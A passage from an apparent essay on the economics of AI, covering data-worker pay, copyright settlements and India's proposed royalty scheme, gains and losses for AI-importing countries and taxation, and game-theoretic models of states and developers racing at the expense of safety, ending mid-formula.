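
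Competition explains most of the low pay. Pay in Madagascar matched pay for similar local jobs, as one would expect if clients could easily find other workers, and had little to do with how much the finished product earned. Pay may also be low partly because customers never learn how much human work goes into AI, as the researchers suggest.

### From two dollars an hour to eighty-five

*Time* reported in January 2023 that Kenyans who labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI had agreed to pay their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, $12.50 an hour, so the workers received at most 16% of that.

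As models learned to do the simple tasks themselves, developers began to buy more work from doctors, lawyers, programmers and scientists, who write difficult problems and grade the models' answers. Mercor, an American company that recruits such experts, said in October 2025 that it paid them more than $85 an hour on average and more than $1.5 million a day in total. At that rate, it would pay them about $550 million a year.

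Experts can be paid more than other data workers without collecting rent, which is pay above what they could earn elsewhere. A lawyer who earns $85 an hour from an AI company collects none if ordinary clients would pay the same, while a Kenyan who would otherwise earn $1 an hour collects some from a wage of $2. Experts are paid more because they have better alternatives and are harder to replace. Their advantage lasts only as long as models cannot do the work, and it mostly benefits countries that already have many highly paid professionals.

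### Licences and court settlements

AI developers pay copyright owners mainly when the owners can threaten a lawsuit or offer something that is hard to copy. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's 2024 deal with News Corp, the *Journal*'s publisher, could be worth more than $250 million over five years, and that Amazon would pay the *New York Times* $20–25 million a year. Together with Google's payments to Reddit, these deals come to about $130 million a year, less than a quarter of what Mercor alone pays its experts. Developers have to pay experts because the answers they want have not been written yet, whereas they can copy articles that already exist.

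Book authors have received more by suing. In July 2026 an American judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites. It covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers had claimed 91 per cent of them, according to the Associated Press report *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

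The $3,000 compensates authors for the way Anthropic obtained their books, not for training on them, which an earlier ruling in the case had found lawful. If Anthropic had bought one copy of each book, it would probably have owed the authors nothing more. The settlement covers only books registered with the US Copyright Office, which excludes most books published in other countries, even if Anthropic used them.

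In October, lawyers for both sides expected the first payments to go out in the week of 23 November, according to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026). These were to be about $2,200 a book, roughly 70 per cent of each award. Anthropic's IPO in November made the last $450 million due within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026). The whole settlement, which unlike a royalty will not recur, equals a third of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 but less than a tenth of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

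### India's plan for compulsory royalties

A government can organise the suppliers by law instead. In December 2025 a committee set up by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) proposed this in *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025). Developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to, and owners could not refuse. In return, developers would pay a percentage of their worldwide revenue from the resulting AI system.

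A government-appointed committee would set the percentage and review it every three years, and either side could challenge it in court. Developers would owe nothing until they earned revenue, but those already selling models would also have to pay for past training. A single non-profit body would collect the money and divide it among organisations for each type of work, such as music or literature. Those organisations would pay anyone who had registered a work, including non-members.

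The committee rejected the Shapley value because no known method can reliably measure how much a particular work contributed to a large model. It chose a flat percentage instead but did not specify the rate. As a precedent, it cited a case in which Indian radio stations had to pay music owners 2 per cent of their advertising revenue.

In the archive example, all the owners would negotiate together but would give up the right to refuse. Their payment would therefore depend on what the government's committee thought fair, and they could not threaten to withdraw.

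Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented from the committee's majority. It wants developers to be free to train on lawfully accessible works unless the owner opts out. The majority replied that small creators often do not know how to opt out and cannot check whether developers comply.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology firms, objects that a charge on worldwide revenue works like a digital services tax aimed at American companies, and that paying by the number of registered works would reward junk (CCIA, 2026). The first objection has force, because if India charged 2 per cent of worldwide revenue and 49 other countries did the same, developers would owe all their revenue. In a separate submission, CCIA urged the US trade representative to treat India's plan and Australia's revenue-sharing code as part of a systematic effort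 against American technology.

Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, doubts that creators would receive much of the money. Reddy (2026), in *Takshashila Policy Advisory*, points to 52 billion rupees that officials collected for a labour welfare fund but did not pay out. He prefers data cooperatives, which could pool works, manage opt-outs and negotiate for their members. Unlike the compulsory body, a cooperative could refuse a bad offer. But if several cooperatives sold similar material, developers could play them off against each other, as with the separate archives.

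Reddy also warns that developers might leave India, as technology platforms withdrew news in Canada when a law required them to pay publishers. Meta did block news on Facebook and Instagram in 2023, but Google, which had more use for news in its search results, agreed to pay C$100 million a year.

Whether AI developers paid the royalty or left India would depend on the rate. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace of about $68 billion a year, a royalty of 2 per cent of worldwide revenue would be $1.36 billion. If India provided 5 per cent of its sales, the royalty would take 40 per cent of its Indian revenue, and leaving might be cheaper. A charge of 2 per cent on Indian sales alone would cost $68 million and give the company little reason to leave.

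The plan, which would require a change to India's copyright law, has stalled. In early October 2026 the committee had gone quiet and a second paper promised for February was still unwritten, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). In July the Delhi High Court refused to order an interim halt to OpenAI's alleged use of articles from the news agency ANI. The judge provisionally found that the training was fair dealing, a use the law allows without permission, as Thyagarajan reported in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* (2026). If that view prevails, Indian copyright owners will have little leverage in private negotiations with developers, and Parliament will have to legislate for any general payment.

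### Small sums beside the other links

Even at 2 per cent of worldwide revenue, Anthropic's Indian royalty would be about a hundredth of Nvidia's annual operating profit. Divided among ten million registered works, it would come to $136 each. The publishers' and Reddit's licences described above are worth about a thousandth of Nvidia's profit.

A royalty on revenue would also fall on AI developers, the companies in the supply chain with the least profit to share. Of the insurer's $100, the royalty would take $2 from a developer that already loses $3, while the cloud firm would keep its $17 and Nvidia its $12. If every developer had to pay, they could pass some of the cost on to customers, including those in India. To get a share of the larger rents, a government would have to tax chips or cloud computing, or wait until developers earn rents of their own.

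## What countries that buy AI from abroad gain and lose

Most countries have no large AI developer or chip designer, so AI affects them mainly as customers. Their firms pay foreign companies a fee for a service that may be cheaper than the workers it replaces. Whether the country gains overall depends on the size of the fee and on what the replaced workers do next. Some economists who have modelled this expect small gains nearly everywhere, while others expect poor countries to lose much of what they have gained from trade.

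### A worked example

Suppose a firm pays workers 20 to do a task, and a foreign company offers an AI service that does it equally well. The workers find other jobs, where they produce and earn 14. The firm's sales stay the same.

The country keeps the firm's sales and gains the 14 that the workers now produce elsewhere, but it sends the fee abroad, so its national income changes by 14 minus the fee. The firm saves 20 in wages, so it adopts the service at any fee below 20. If the fee is between 14 and 20, the firm gains but national income falls.

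The table assumes that each task costs the seller 4 in computing and other expenses.

| Fee | Firm | Workers | Importing country | Foreign seller | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +16 | −6 | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| 14 | +6 | −6 | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| 18 | +2 | −6 | −4 | +14 | +10 |

AI creates the same gain of 10 in every row, and the fee only determines who gets it. At a fee of 18, the seller collects more than the whole gain, and the importing country loses the difference.

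But the replaced workers now earn only 14, so the firm could try to hire them back for 15 instead of paying 18 for the AI service. If that is easy, the seller cannot charge much more than 14, and the country roughly breaks even at worst. The country loses at a price of 18 only if switching back to workers is expensive, for example because a union agreement still sets the wage at 20 or the firm would have to train a new team.

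### When the foreign seller has market power

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, modelled an economy that imports its AI. It has one sector of many firms that sell slightly different products and can use AI, and another sector that cannot use it. Neither sector exports, so firms that adopt AI can expand only as far as domestic demand allows. A firm that adopts AI no longer needs unskilled workers, who all move to the other sector and push down pay there.

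The foreign seller can charge each firm a usage fee for each unit of AI and a fixed access fee, and the money from both goes abroad. The usage fee raises the cost of everything the firm makes. Firms add a percentage mark-up to their costs, so with a mark-up of 25 per cent, an extra $1 of usage fees per product raises its price by $1.25. The access fee does not change the cost of making each additional product, but it means fewer firms can afford to stay in business, so customers have less choice.

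Athey and Scott Morton combine these effects in one formula for real income with AI divided by real income without it:

(m₀ ÷ m₁)^α × (F ÷ (F + φ))^(α ÷ (σ − 1)) × (Y₁ ÷ Y₀)^(1 + α ÷ (σ − 1))

Here m₀ and m₁ are the cost of making one unit before and after AI, and Y₀ and Y₁ are national income before and after AI, measured in the prices of the sector without AI. F is the fixed cost each firm already pays, φ is the access fee, α is the share of spending that goes to the AI-using sector, and σ measures how readily customers switch between its products.

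Suppose α is 0.4, σ is 5, AI cuts unit costs by a fifth, and the access fee is a quarter of F. Cheaper production then raises real income by about 9 per cent, and the loss of variety lowers it by about 2 per cent. The country is still about 2 per cent better off if fees and lower wages reduce national income by 4 per cent, but about 2 per cent worse off if they reduce it by 8 per cent.

The same model can produce what Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm", in which displaced workers lose once when AI arrives and again when its seller raises the price. If firms either adopt AI completely or not at all, a small price rise brings no jobs back and makes the AI-using sector's products more expensive. In standard trade theory, by contrast, the price rise would help displaced workers because some firms would go back to employing them. In the worked example, the workers earn 14 whether the fee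 is 4 or 18. If they spend 40 per cent of their income in the AI-using sector and the higher fee raises prices there by 25 per cent, their 14 buys only what 12.8 bought before.

The double harm is worst when skilled and unskilled workers can easily replace each other in the sector without AI. If that sector needs both in fairly fixed proportions, a higher fee can instead help unskilled workers, because skilled workers move there from the shrinking AI-using sector and need unskilled workers alongside them.

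A firm would do better without AI if the seller's combination of usage and access fees exceeded a limit that Athey and Scott Morton call the adoption frontier. This limit is lower once all the firm's rivals have adopted AI, because the displaced workers are then cheaper to hire back. A monopolist often sets its fees right at the limit. The limit may rise over time if a country loses skills that are expensive to rebuild, because its firms would then struggle to go back to working without AI.

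Athey and Scott Morton offer a theory, not an estimate, and their main results assume a single seller. But Anthropic has been cutting its prices, and deployers can now download free models, so importers are probably paying fees well below the limit.

### The OECD's estimate of the gains

*AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) gives a more optimistic picture. The study, by economists at Harvard's Growth Lab and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimates how much AI will add to incomes in OECD and G20 countries over ten years.

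The researchers started with experiments that compared people doing tasks with and without AI. The gains ranged from 14 per cent in customer service to 56 per cent in coding, and they settled on 30 per cent. They multiplied this by the share of each sector's work that AI can help with and by the expected rise in the share of firms that use it. For example, if AI can help with half of the work in banking, and the share of banks using it rises by 40 percentage points, productivity in banking increases by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6 per cent, over the decade.

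The researchers then put these sector gains into a model of world trade with 76 countries and 45 sectors, using 2019 trade data. A sector that becomes more productive cuts its prices, which helps its customers at home and abroad and takes sales from its competitors. The three scenarios differ in how fast firms adopt AI. The medium and fast ones also assume AI can help with more tasks than language models could in 2023.

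| Scenario | Firms adopt AI as fast as they adopted | Extra growth in income per person, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Electricity | 0.03 to 0.4 |
| Medium | Computers and the internet | 0.1 to 0.95 |
| Fast | Mobile phones | 0.2 to 1.2 |

In the study's medium scenario, its central case, AI makes people about 1 per cent richer after ten years in the countries that gain least and about 10 per cent richer in those that gain most. Mexico and Colombia are near the bottom, and Luxembourg, Switzerland and the United States are near the top. Most of the difference comes from how many firms use AI. If the lowest-ranked countries adopted it as widely as the United States, their extra productivity growth would rise from about 0.1 to about 0.7 percentage points a year. The starting figures for Latin America are less reliable because they are statistical predictions, not survey results.

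Cheaper imports account for up to half of the total gain in some Latin American and central and eastern European countries. These imports are goods and services that other countries make with the help of AI, such as insurance, software or cars, not AI itself.

Filippucci, Gal and colleagues estimated what each country would gain if it alone adopted no AI. The median OECD country would gain only about 0.03 percentage points a year, according to a summary of the study. Its imports would become cheaper, but its exporters would have to match the prices of foreign competitors that use AI, and those losses would cancel most of the gain.

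Firms might also learn from their foreign suppliers how to use AI. Mexico's gain roughly triples if this learning is assumed to be strong, but learning adds little under assumptions based on how past inventions spread through patents.

### Countries that live by cheap labour

The outlook is worse for countries that sell cheap labour. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, argue that AI could reverse the gains developing countries have made from joining the world economy over the past half century. They reason that AI reduces the need for labour and natural resources, which poorer countries' main exports use heavily, and that it tends to produce markets in which a few winners, mostly in rich countries, take nearly everything.

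Suppose a country sells call-centre services for 100 a year and spends the money on imports. AI then lowers the world price of call-centre work by 40 per cent and the price of the country's imports by 10 per cent. The same work now earns 60, which buys what 67 used to buy. The country's call centres can adopt AI to stay in business, but they will employ fewer people and still have to sell at the lower price.

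Low wages do not fully protect workers from automation. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), a post by the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, compares a robot that costs $50,000 a year with the workers it might replace. Replacing a worker in Seattle who earns $65,000 would save $15,000 a year, while replacing one in Lilongwe, Malawi, who earns $2,000 would lose $48,000. Employers in Malawi would therefore keep their workers for longer. But exporters there also compete with automated factories elsewhere, and low wages help them only as long as those factories cost more to run.

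The post also estimates that if developing countries outside China adopted AI ten years after the richest countries, their average income after 25 years would be about a fifth of what it would have been had they adopted it at the same time. This assumes that machines take over nearly all work in the leading economies within 15 years and that growth there reaches 18 per cent a year. Even with the delay, poorer countries become richer than they are now.

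### Why the models disagree

The price of AI explains much of the disagreement. Filippucci and colleagues do not subtract what importers pay foreign AI firms, because they expect competition between developers to pass the gains on to users over the next ten years, unless strong monopolies emerge. In their medium scenario, the countries that gain least are about 1 per cent richer after a decade, so fees of 1 per cent of national income would cancel their gain.

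Fees are far below that level now. Anthropic's sales are about $68 billion a year. If a third came from outside the United States, foreign customers would be paying about $23 billion, or roughly 0.03 per cent of the combined income of all other countries. If all developers together collected ten times that amount from foreign customers, the share would still be only about 0.3 per cent.

The models also differ in what happens to displaced workers. Filippucci and colleagues assume AI doesn't change the share of people who have jobs. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, everyone also stays in work, but displaced workers crowd into one sector and lower its wages. Korinek and Stiglitz think demand for labour could fall across poorer countries as a whole.

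How much work AI takes over also matters. The Coefficient Giving estimate assumes that machines can do nearly every job, and experiments with office workers cannot show what would happen in that case. The OECD study is the better guide if AI only makes existing staff faster. If AI replaces most of them, the results depend on who owns it and what it costs, which the OECD study does not model.

### Caps, competition and home-grown models

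An importing country can try to lower the fee by capping the price of AI. Suppose the firm in the worked example pays its fee of 18 for each task as ten units of AI at 1.80 each. If the government caps the price at 0.40 a unit, the seller can add an access fee of 14 and still collect 18. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that a government has to regulate both the unit price and the access fee. It also has to know roughly what the service costs to provide, because a seller will leave the market if the cap is too low, and it loses little by leaving a small country's market. Caps that many countries adopted together would be harder to avoid, but they could also reduce the reward for developing better models.

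Competition between sellers also keeps prices down, and it doesn't require a regulator to guess the right price. Athey and Scott Morton point out that even if several good models exist worldwide, not every provider will adapt its product to a small country. A government could lower the cost of adapting by paying for data in the national language, and it could ban contracts that stop customers from using a rival. It can also bargain with developers by offering access to things they want, such as public records or the banking system.

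A model of its own would limit what foreign sellers could charge the country, even if few firms used it. If a local or free model could do the task in the worked example for 7, the foreign seller could not charge more than 7 for a service of the same quality, and the country would gain 7 instead of losing 4. Adapting a published model is much cheaper than training one from scratch. But the country would still rent or buy foreign chips to run it, so part of the 7 spent on the task would go abroad, and the country would depend on developers continuing to publish models.

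Governments can also raise displaced workers' earnings elsewhere above 14. If training and hiring in health care and education raised those earnings to 17, the country would be better off by 3, whatever the fee. This policy costs public money but does not need the seller's cooperation.

### Taxing AI income at its source

A government can tax the fee a foreign AI firm charges instead of lowering it. The tax moves profit from the firm to the buying country. Leading states pursue the same kind of rent-shifting with subsidies and export controls.

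Ordinary corporate tax raises little from foreign AI companies, because the local subsidiary can pass its profit to the foreign parent as a licence fee, as in the earlier Irish example. Suppose a British subsidiary has sales of 100 and pays its American parent a licence fee of 40, which leaves it no profit. A 10 per cent tax on its sales would raise 10. A 30 per cent withholding tax, which a government takes from a payment as it leaves the country, would raise 12 from the fee.

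*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) compares such taxes in a computer simulation of a country that imports AI and robots. The simulation follows many individual households, a firm, a government and a foreign owner, and its accounts record every payment as someone else's income. The foreign owner takes a quarter of the value that AI and office workers produce together. This income equals about 13 per cent of the country's output, and the owner spends it on shares in the country's companies.

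| Policy | Revenue, % of output | Foreign-owned share of the country's capital |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on robots' income | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% withholding tax on the licence fee, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |
| Robot tax, AI levy and local data centres | 5.2 | 48% |

Only the AI levy and the withholding tax reach the profits held abroad. The robot tax raises some money from machines that cannot leave the country, but it does not tax the licence fee. A tax on residents' wealth would not tax the fee either, since the owner lives elsewhere. Moving the data centres into or out of the country makes no difference to revenue in the long run, because the large profits come from the model, not the servers.

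The 13 per cent is an assumption, and it is several hundred times what foreign customers now pay Anthropic. Wossnig tried shares for the owner from a tenth to two fifths, and the ranking of the taxes stayed the same. The ownership figures are less robust. If the foreign owner spends all its income on goods instead of shares, its stake in the country's companies falls from about 70 per cent to nothing, although the country then invests less and produces about a quarter less. If the owner responds to a tax by offering less AI, output also falls. In one version, it drops to about 78 per cent of the untaxed level, a figure Wossnig describes as illustrative.

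Competition also affects who pays a tax on AI sales. In the worked example, a seller that charges 18 can raise its price by at most 2 before the firm switches back to workers, so it would have to absorb most of a large tax. A seller that charges 4 and has costs of 4 has no profit to give up, so it would pass the tax on to its customers. As long as developers make little or no profit, a tax on their sales would therefore fall largely on the importing country's own firms.

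Wossnig notes that tax treaties also limit withholding taxes. The treaty between Britain and the United States sets the rate on most licence fees at zero, so Britain could not charge 30 per cent without renegotiating or breaking it.

### Digital taxes and American retaliation

Some countries already tax the sales of foreign technology firms through digital services taxes, which apply to revenue from local users wherever the firm books its profit. Britain's rate is 2 per cent. According to *Polska idzie śladem Francji i Wielkiej Brytanii* (2026), an overview in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, France, Italy and Austria have similar taxes, while Canada and Turkey have given way to American pressure. Canada dropped its 3 per cent tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

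These taxes mostly don't cover AI, because governments designed them for search engines, social networks and online marketplaces. Poland's draft law, published on 31 July 2026, would from 2027 charge 3 per cent on revenue from advertising, social networks and the sale of user data, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rząd pokazuje projekt podatku od cyfrowych gigantów. Nowa danina od 2027 roku* (2026). The tax would apply to groups that earn at least €1 billion worldwide and 25 million złoty in Poland. A Polish bank's payments for access to a model would fall into none of these categories, although revenue from advertisements in a chatbot might.

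The United States objects to these taxes because nearly all the firms that pay them are American. On 26 June 2026, Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on all goods from any country that imposes such a tax, and said the tariff would override existing trade deals (Xinhua, *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax*, 2026). The European Union had ratified its own trade deal with Washington the day before (Stan, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*, 2026).

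It is unclear how Trump could carry out the threat immediately. In February the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had imposed under emergency powers, and Xinhua notes that the law he used to replace them allows tariffs for only 150 days. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the government impose tariffs in response to unfair trade practices, but only after an investigation, which usually takes months. In July, Trump announced that the United States would investigate the EU's treatment of American technology companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*.

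Poland still published its draft five weeks after the threat. The government expects the tax to raise about 31.7 billion złoty over ten years, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji chce nowego podatku. Budżet ma zyskać na nim miliardy* (2026). That is less than $1 billion a year, while Poland sells more than $10 billion of goods a year to the United States. If the tariff were certain to follow, the tax would not be worth it for Poland alone.

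An EU-wide tax would be safer for each member, because the United States would have to put tariffs on a much larger share of its imports to retaliate. Interia Biznes' *Bruksela szykuje nowy podatek. Szuka pieniędzy u gigantów* reports that EU leaders were discussing one in November, but that António Costa, the president of the European Council, warned it might provoke Trump. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, supported the tax after a summit that ended on 27 November without agreement on the EU budget.

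### The stalled tax deal

Governments had planned to replace digital services taxes with a common rule. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on the outline of a deal negotiated through the OECD. It covered multinationals with worldwide sales above €20 billion and profits above 10 per cent of sales. Their customers' countries could tax a quarter of the profit above that 10 per cent.

The rule would have applied to the profitable parts of the AI value chain but not to the developers. Nvidia's profits above 10 per cent of sales came to about $108 billion in its last financial year, so other countries could have taxed roughly $27 billion of them. Anthropic, which is not yet profitable, would have owed nothing under it.

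The treaty needed to apply the rule never opened for signature, and in January 2025 Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States. The other half of the deal, a 15 per cent minimum tax on multinationals' profits, is in force in many countries, but in January 2026 governments agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main provisions. On 30 October 2026 the countries in the OECD's tax body asked the organisation to draw up a plan for further work on the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

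United Nations negotiators are working on an alternative and have published drafts of three binding agreements, with about a year left before their deadline, according to *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026), an update from Eurodad, a network of campaign groups. One agreement covers taxes on services sold across borders. Some states also want to oblige members to renegotiate existing tax treaties to match, as Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations* reported in August. That could remove the limits on withholding taxes between members. But the United States walked out of the talks in February 2025, and a country cannot change its treaty with the United States without US agreement.

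## The view that a large prize drives the leading states to race

Importing countries can try to tax AI profits or bargain them down, while the leading states can try to win them for their own firms. If a government believes that the first country to build the most advanced AI will collect most of the profits, it has a reason to hurry and to keep safety rules lenient. Its rival has the same reason, so both may take risks that neither would take if it could count on the other to slow down. Part of this argument comes from trade theory that predates the AI industry.

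### Subsidies that win foreign profits

In a competitive market, a country usually loses by subsidising its exports, because foreign buyers get the subsidy as a lower price. James Brander and Barbara Spencer showed in *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* (1985) that a country can gain from a subsidy when a few firms earn rents. In their model, two firms in different countries make the same product and sell all of it in a third country. Each government tries to maximise its own firm's profit minus the cost of any subsidy.

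Suppose two firms, one in country A and one in country B, sell the same product, which costs each of them $40 a unit to make. Nobody buys at $100, and buyers take another million units for every dollar off that price. Without subsidies, each firm sells 20 million units at $60 and earns $400 million. Then country A pays its firm $12 a unit. A's firm now gains by selling more, and B's firm, expecting this, sells less to avoid pushing the price down further. A's firm sells 28 million units and B's sells 16 million, at $56 each. After paying for the subsidy, country A has $448 million, while country B has $256 million.

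A's firm could not have done this just by announcing that it would sell 28 million units. The subsidy makes that plan believable, because without the subsidy the rival would know that A's firm would earn more by selling 22 million once the rival had cut back to 16 million.

| What the governments do | Country A, $m | Country B, $m | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | 400 | $60 |
| A subsidises by $12 a unit | 448 | 256 | $56 |
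| Both subsidise by $12 | 288 | 288 | $52 |
| A adopts a safety rule that costs $12 a unit | 144 | 576 | $64 |
| Both adopt the safety rule | 256 | 256 | $68 |

If both countries subsidise, each ends up with $288 million, compared with $400 million if neither does. Neither wants to stop alone, because it would then get only $256 million. The buyers gain, since they pay $8 less per unit.

A safety rule that raises a firm's costs has the opposite effect of a subsidy. If country A adopts the rule alone, it loses $256 million and its rival, B, gains $176 million. If both adopt it, each loses $144 million, so the rule costs A $112 million less as part of an agreement. Export controls can put B's firm at a similar cost disadvantage. If A's controls raised that firm's costs by $12 a unit, A would have $576 million without paying any subsidy, although in practice its own exporters would lose sales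 too.

Research subsidies are closer to the situation in AI. Spencer and Brander (1983) modeled this case in *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy*, with governments acting first and firms responding. Each country can use subsidies to capture more of an industry that earns rents, but they conclude that the producing countries are jointly worse off when they all do so.

The theory depends on how the firms compete. Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman showed in 1986 that if firms compete by setting prices instead of quantities, a government usually does better by taxing its exporter, because the tax encourages both firms to charge more. AI developers compete in both ways. A shortage of computing power limits how much they can sell, but they also compete on price, as Anthropic's recent discounts show.

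In 2022 the United States set aside $39 billion to subsidise chip factories, and in 2024 China put about 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) into the third round of its state chip fund. Both governments also wanted secure supplies of chips, so the spending does not prove that they were after the profits.

### When going faster is dangerous

Rent-shifting wastes money but does not by itself endanger anyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) added danger to the argument and was the first to state the race argument formally for AI. *AI & Society* published the model in 2016.

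In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The parameter e is called "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

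Suppose two teams have e = 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, which neither team knows, and both choose a safety level of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.49, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing, so it gains 0.005 on average. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster is now one point higher, so it loses 0.005 on average. Neither team therefore has a reason to change its safety level, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both teams had chosen any higher level of safety, either would have gained by cutting it.

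In general, the safety level is μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and μ is the top of the capability range. When capability varies more, cutting safety does less to change who wins, so teams take more care.

Enmity can arise without hatred, because e rises as the division of AI profits becomes more unequal. If a rival's success leaves a team with 40 per cent of what its own success would have brought, e is 0.6, and the chance of disaster in the example falls to 17 per cent. If the loser gets half as much as the winner, the chance of disaster falls to zero.

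That result depends on what the teams know about each other. The table gives the chance of disaster for the same two teams.

| What the teams know | Loser gets nothing (e = 1) | Loser gets half as much (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Information adds to the danger because a team that knows it is weak, or sees a rival close behind, has more reason to take risks. The leading states can follow each other's model releases, so their situation is closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top row. In the bottom row, a more even split still reduces the risk, but the risk remains large.

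### A race for 400

Suppose two states compete for a winner-takes-all prize of 400. If both hold their developers back, or both let them go fast, each has an even chance of winning. A state that goes fast while the other holds back wins three times out of four. Each state that goes fast also adds 5 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, in which each state would lose 1,000. The table shows one state's average result.

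| | Rival holds back | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 200 | 50 |
| Go fast | 250 | 100 |

Whatever its rival does, a state that goes fast raises its chance of winning the prize of 400 by 25 percentage points, which is worth 100. It also adds 5 points to the risk of a catastrophe in which it would lose 1,000, an expected loss of 50. Both states therefore go fast, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and each has an expected payoff of 100 instead of 200. Their chances of winning are the same as if both had held back, but they now face a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe.

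The temptation to race depends on the gap between what the winner and the loser get. If the winner gets 300 and the loser 100, the gap is 200, so a 25-point better chance of winning is worth 50, which exactly offsets the expected loss from the added risk. If the loser keeps more than a quarter of the prize, restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the same prize of 400 is split 250 to 150, a state that goes fast alone gets an average of 175 instead of 200.

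Restraint would also be the better choice if each state lost more than 2,000 in a catastrophe, or if each fast state raised the risk by more than 10 points. Two governments that agree about the profits can therefore still disagree about whether to race, because they may estimate the losses or the risk differently.

The example leaves out a lot. A catastrophe would also hurt countries outside the race, so the total harm from going fast is greater than the two states' losses. Real governments can choose intermediate speeds, and they don't know the risks. Users also gain from getting better AI sooner. The example has only one round, but states could compete for new prizes year after year.

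Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who worked at OpenAI, wrote about competition between companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They thought companies might compete indefinitely to stay ahead. They also doubted that moving first is always an advantage, since later firms can use the leader's research and learn more about the market before they enter. Their analysis covers only cases where the first mover has at least a moderate advantage.

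Restraint is easier to sustain when the race has no final round. In the example, a state that races first gains 50 once, but loses 100 in every later round if its rival responds by racing too. Restraint can hold if both governments value the next round at least a third as much as the present one and can see when the other cheats. It breaks down if the winner of one round is likely to win all the later ones.

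Askell and colleagues list five conditions that favour cooperation: trust, large shared gains from cooperating, large shared losses if nobody does, small losses for anyone who cooperates alone, and small gains for anyone who defects alone. Splitting the prize 250 to 150 improves the last two conditions, because a state that holds back alone gets 125 instead of 50, and one that goes fast alone gets 175 instead of 250.

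### How much of the race comes from the prize

Developers might hurry even without a prize for being first, because they want their money sooner and don't bear all the harm they might cause. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates these motives in a model of three identical developers. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it outperforms human scientists in every field.

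Each developer divides its computing between research on more capable models, safety research and serving customers. Safety research gets 5 per cent, and the developer chooses a share for capability research that stays fixed for the whole period. Computing doubles every six months. Quadrupling research computing only doubles the pace of research, but AI assistance makes research ten times as productive over the period.

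In Gan's model, using a capable AI adds danger every month, and training a stronger one adds danger at each step. Safety knowledge reduces both, and a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. Going slower is therefore safer in the main case, even though the period lasts longer. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only add months of exposure, and developers would not slow down, whether racing or following a common rule.

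A catastrophe at any of the three developers wipes out the value of all three. Otherwise, each keeps a basic value, and one also wins a commercial prize worth three times that value. A developer a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

Gan took the starting figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which developers at full speed cross the period in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan then adjusted how much a head start improves the odds until three self-interested developers would choose full speed. The 18 months are therefore an assumption, and the model's results are the slower paces in the table. Under the common rule, all three developers must use the research share that maximises their joint value.

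| | Share of computing for research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Each developer accepts another month of delay only if it removes enough danger. Gan measures danger by adding up the monthly risk rates, which for small risks is close to a probability. Under the common rule, a month is worth waiting for if it removes 0.25 percentage points, which is the cost of getting paid a month later. For a racing developer the threshold is

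N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

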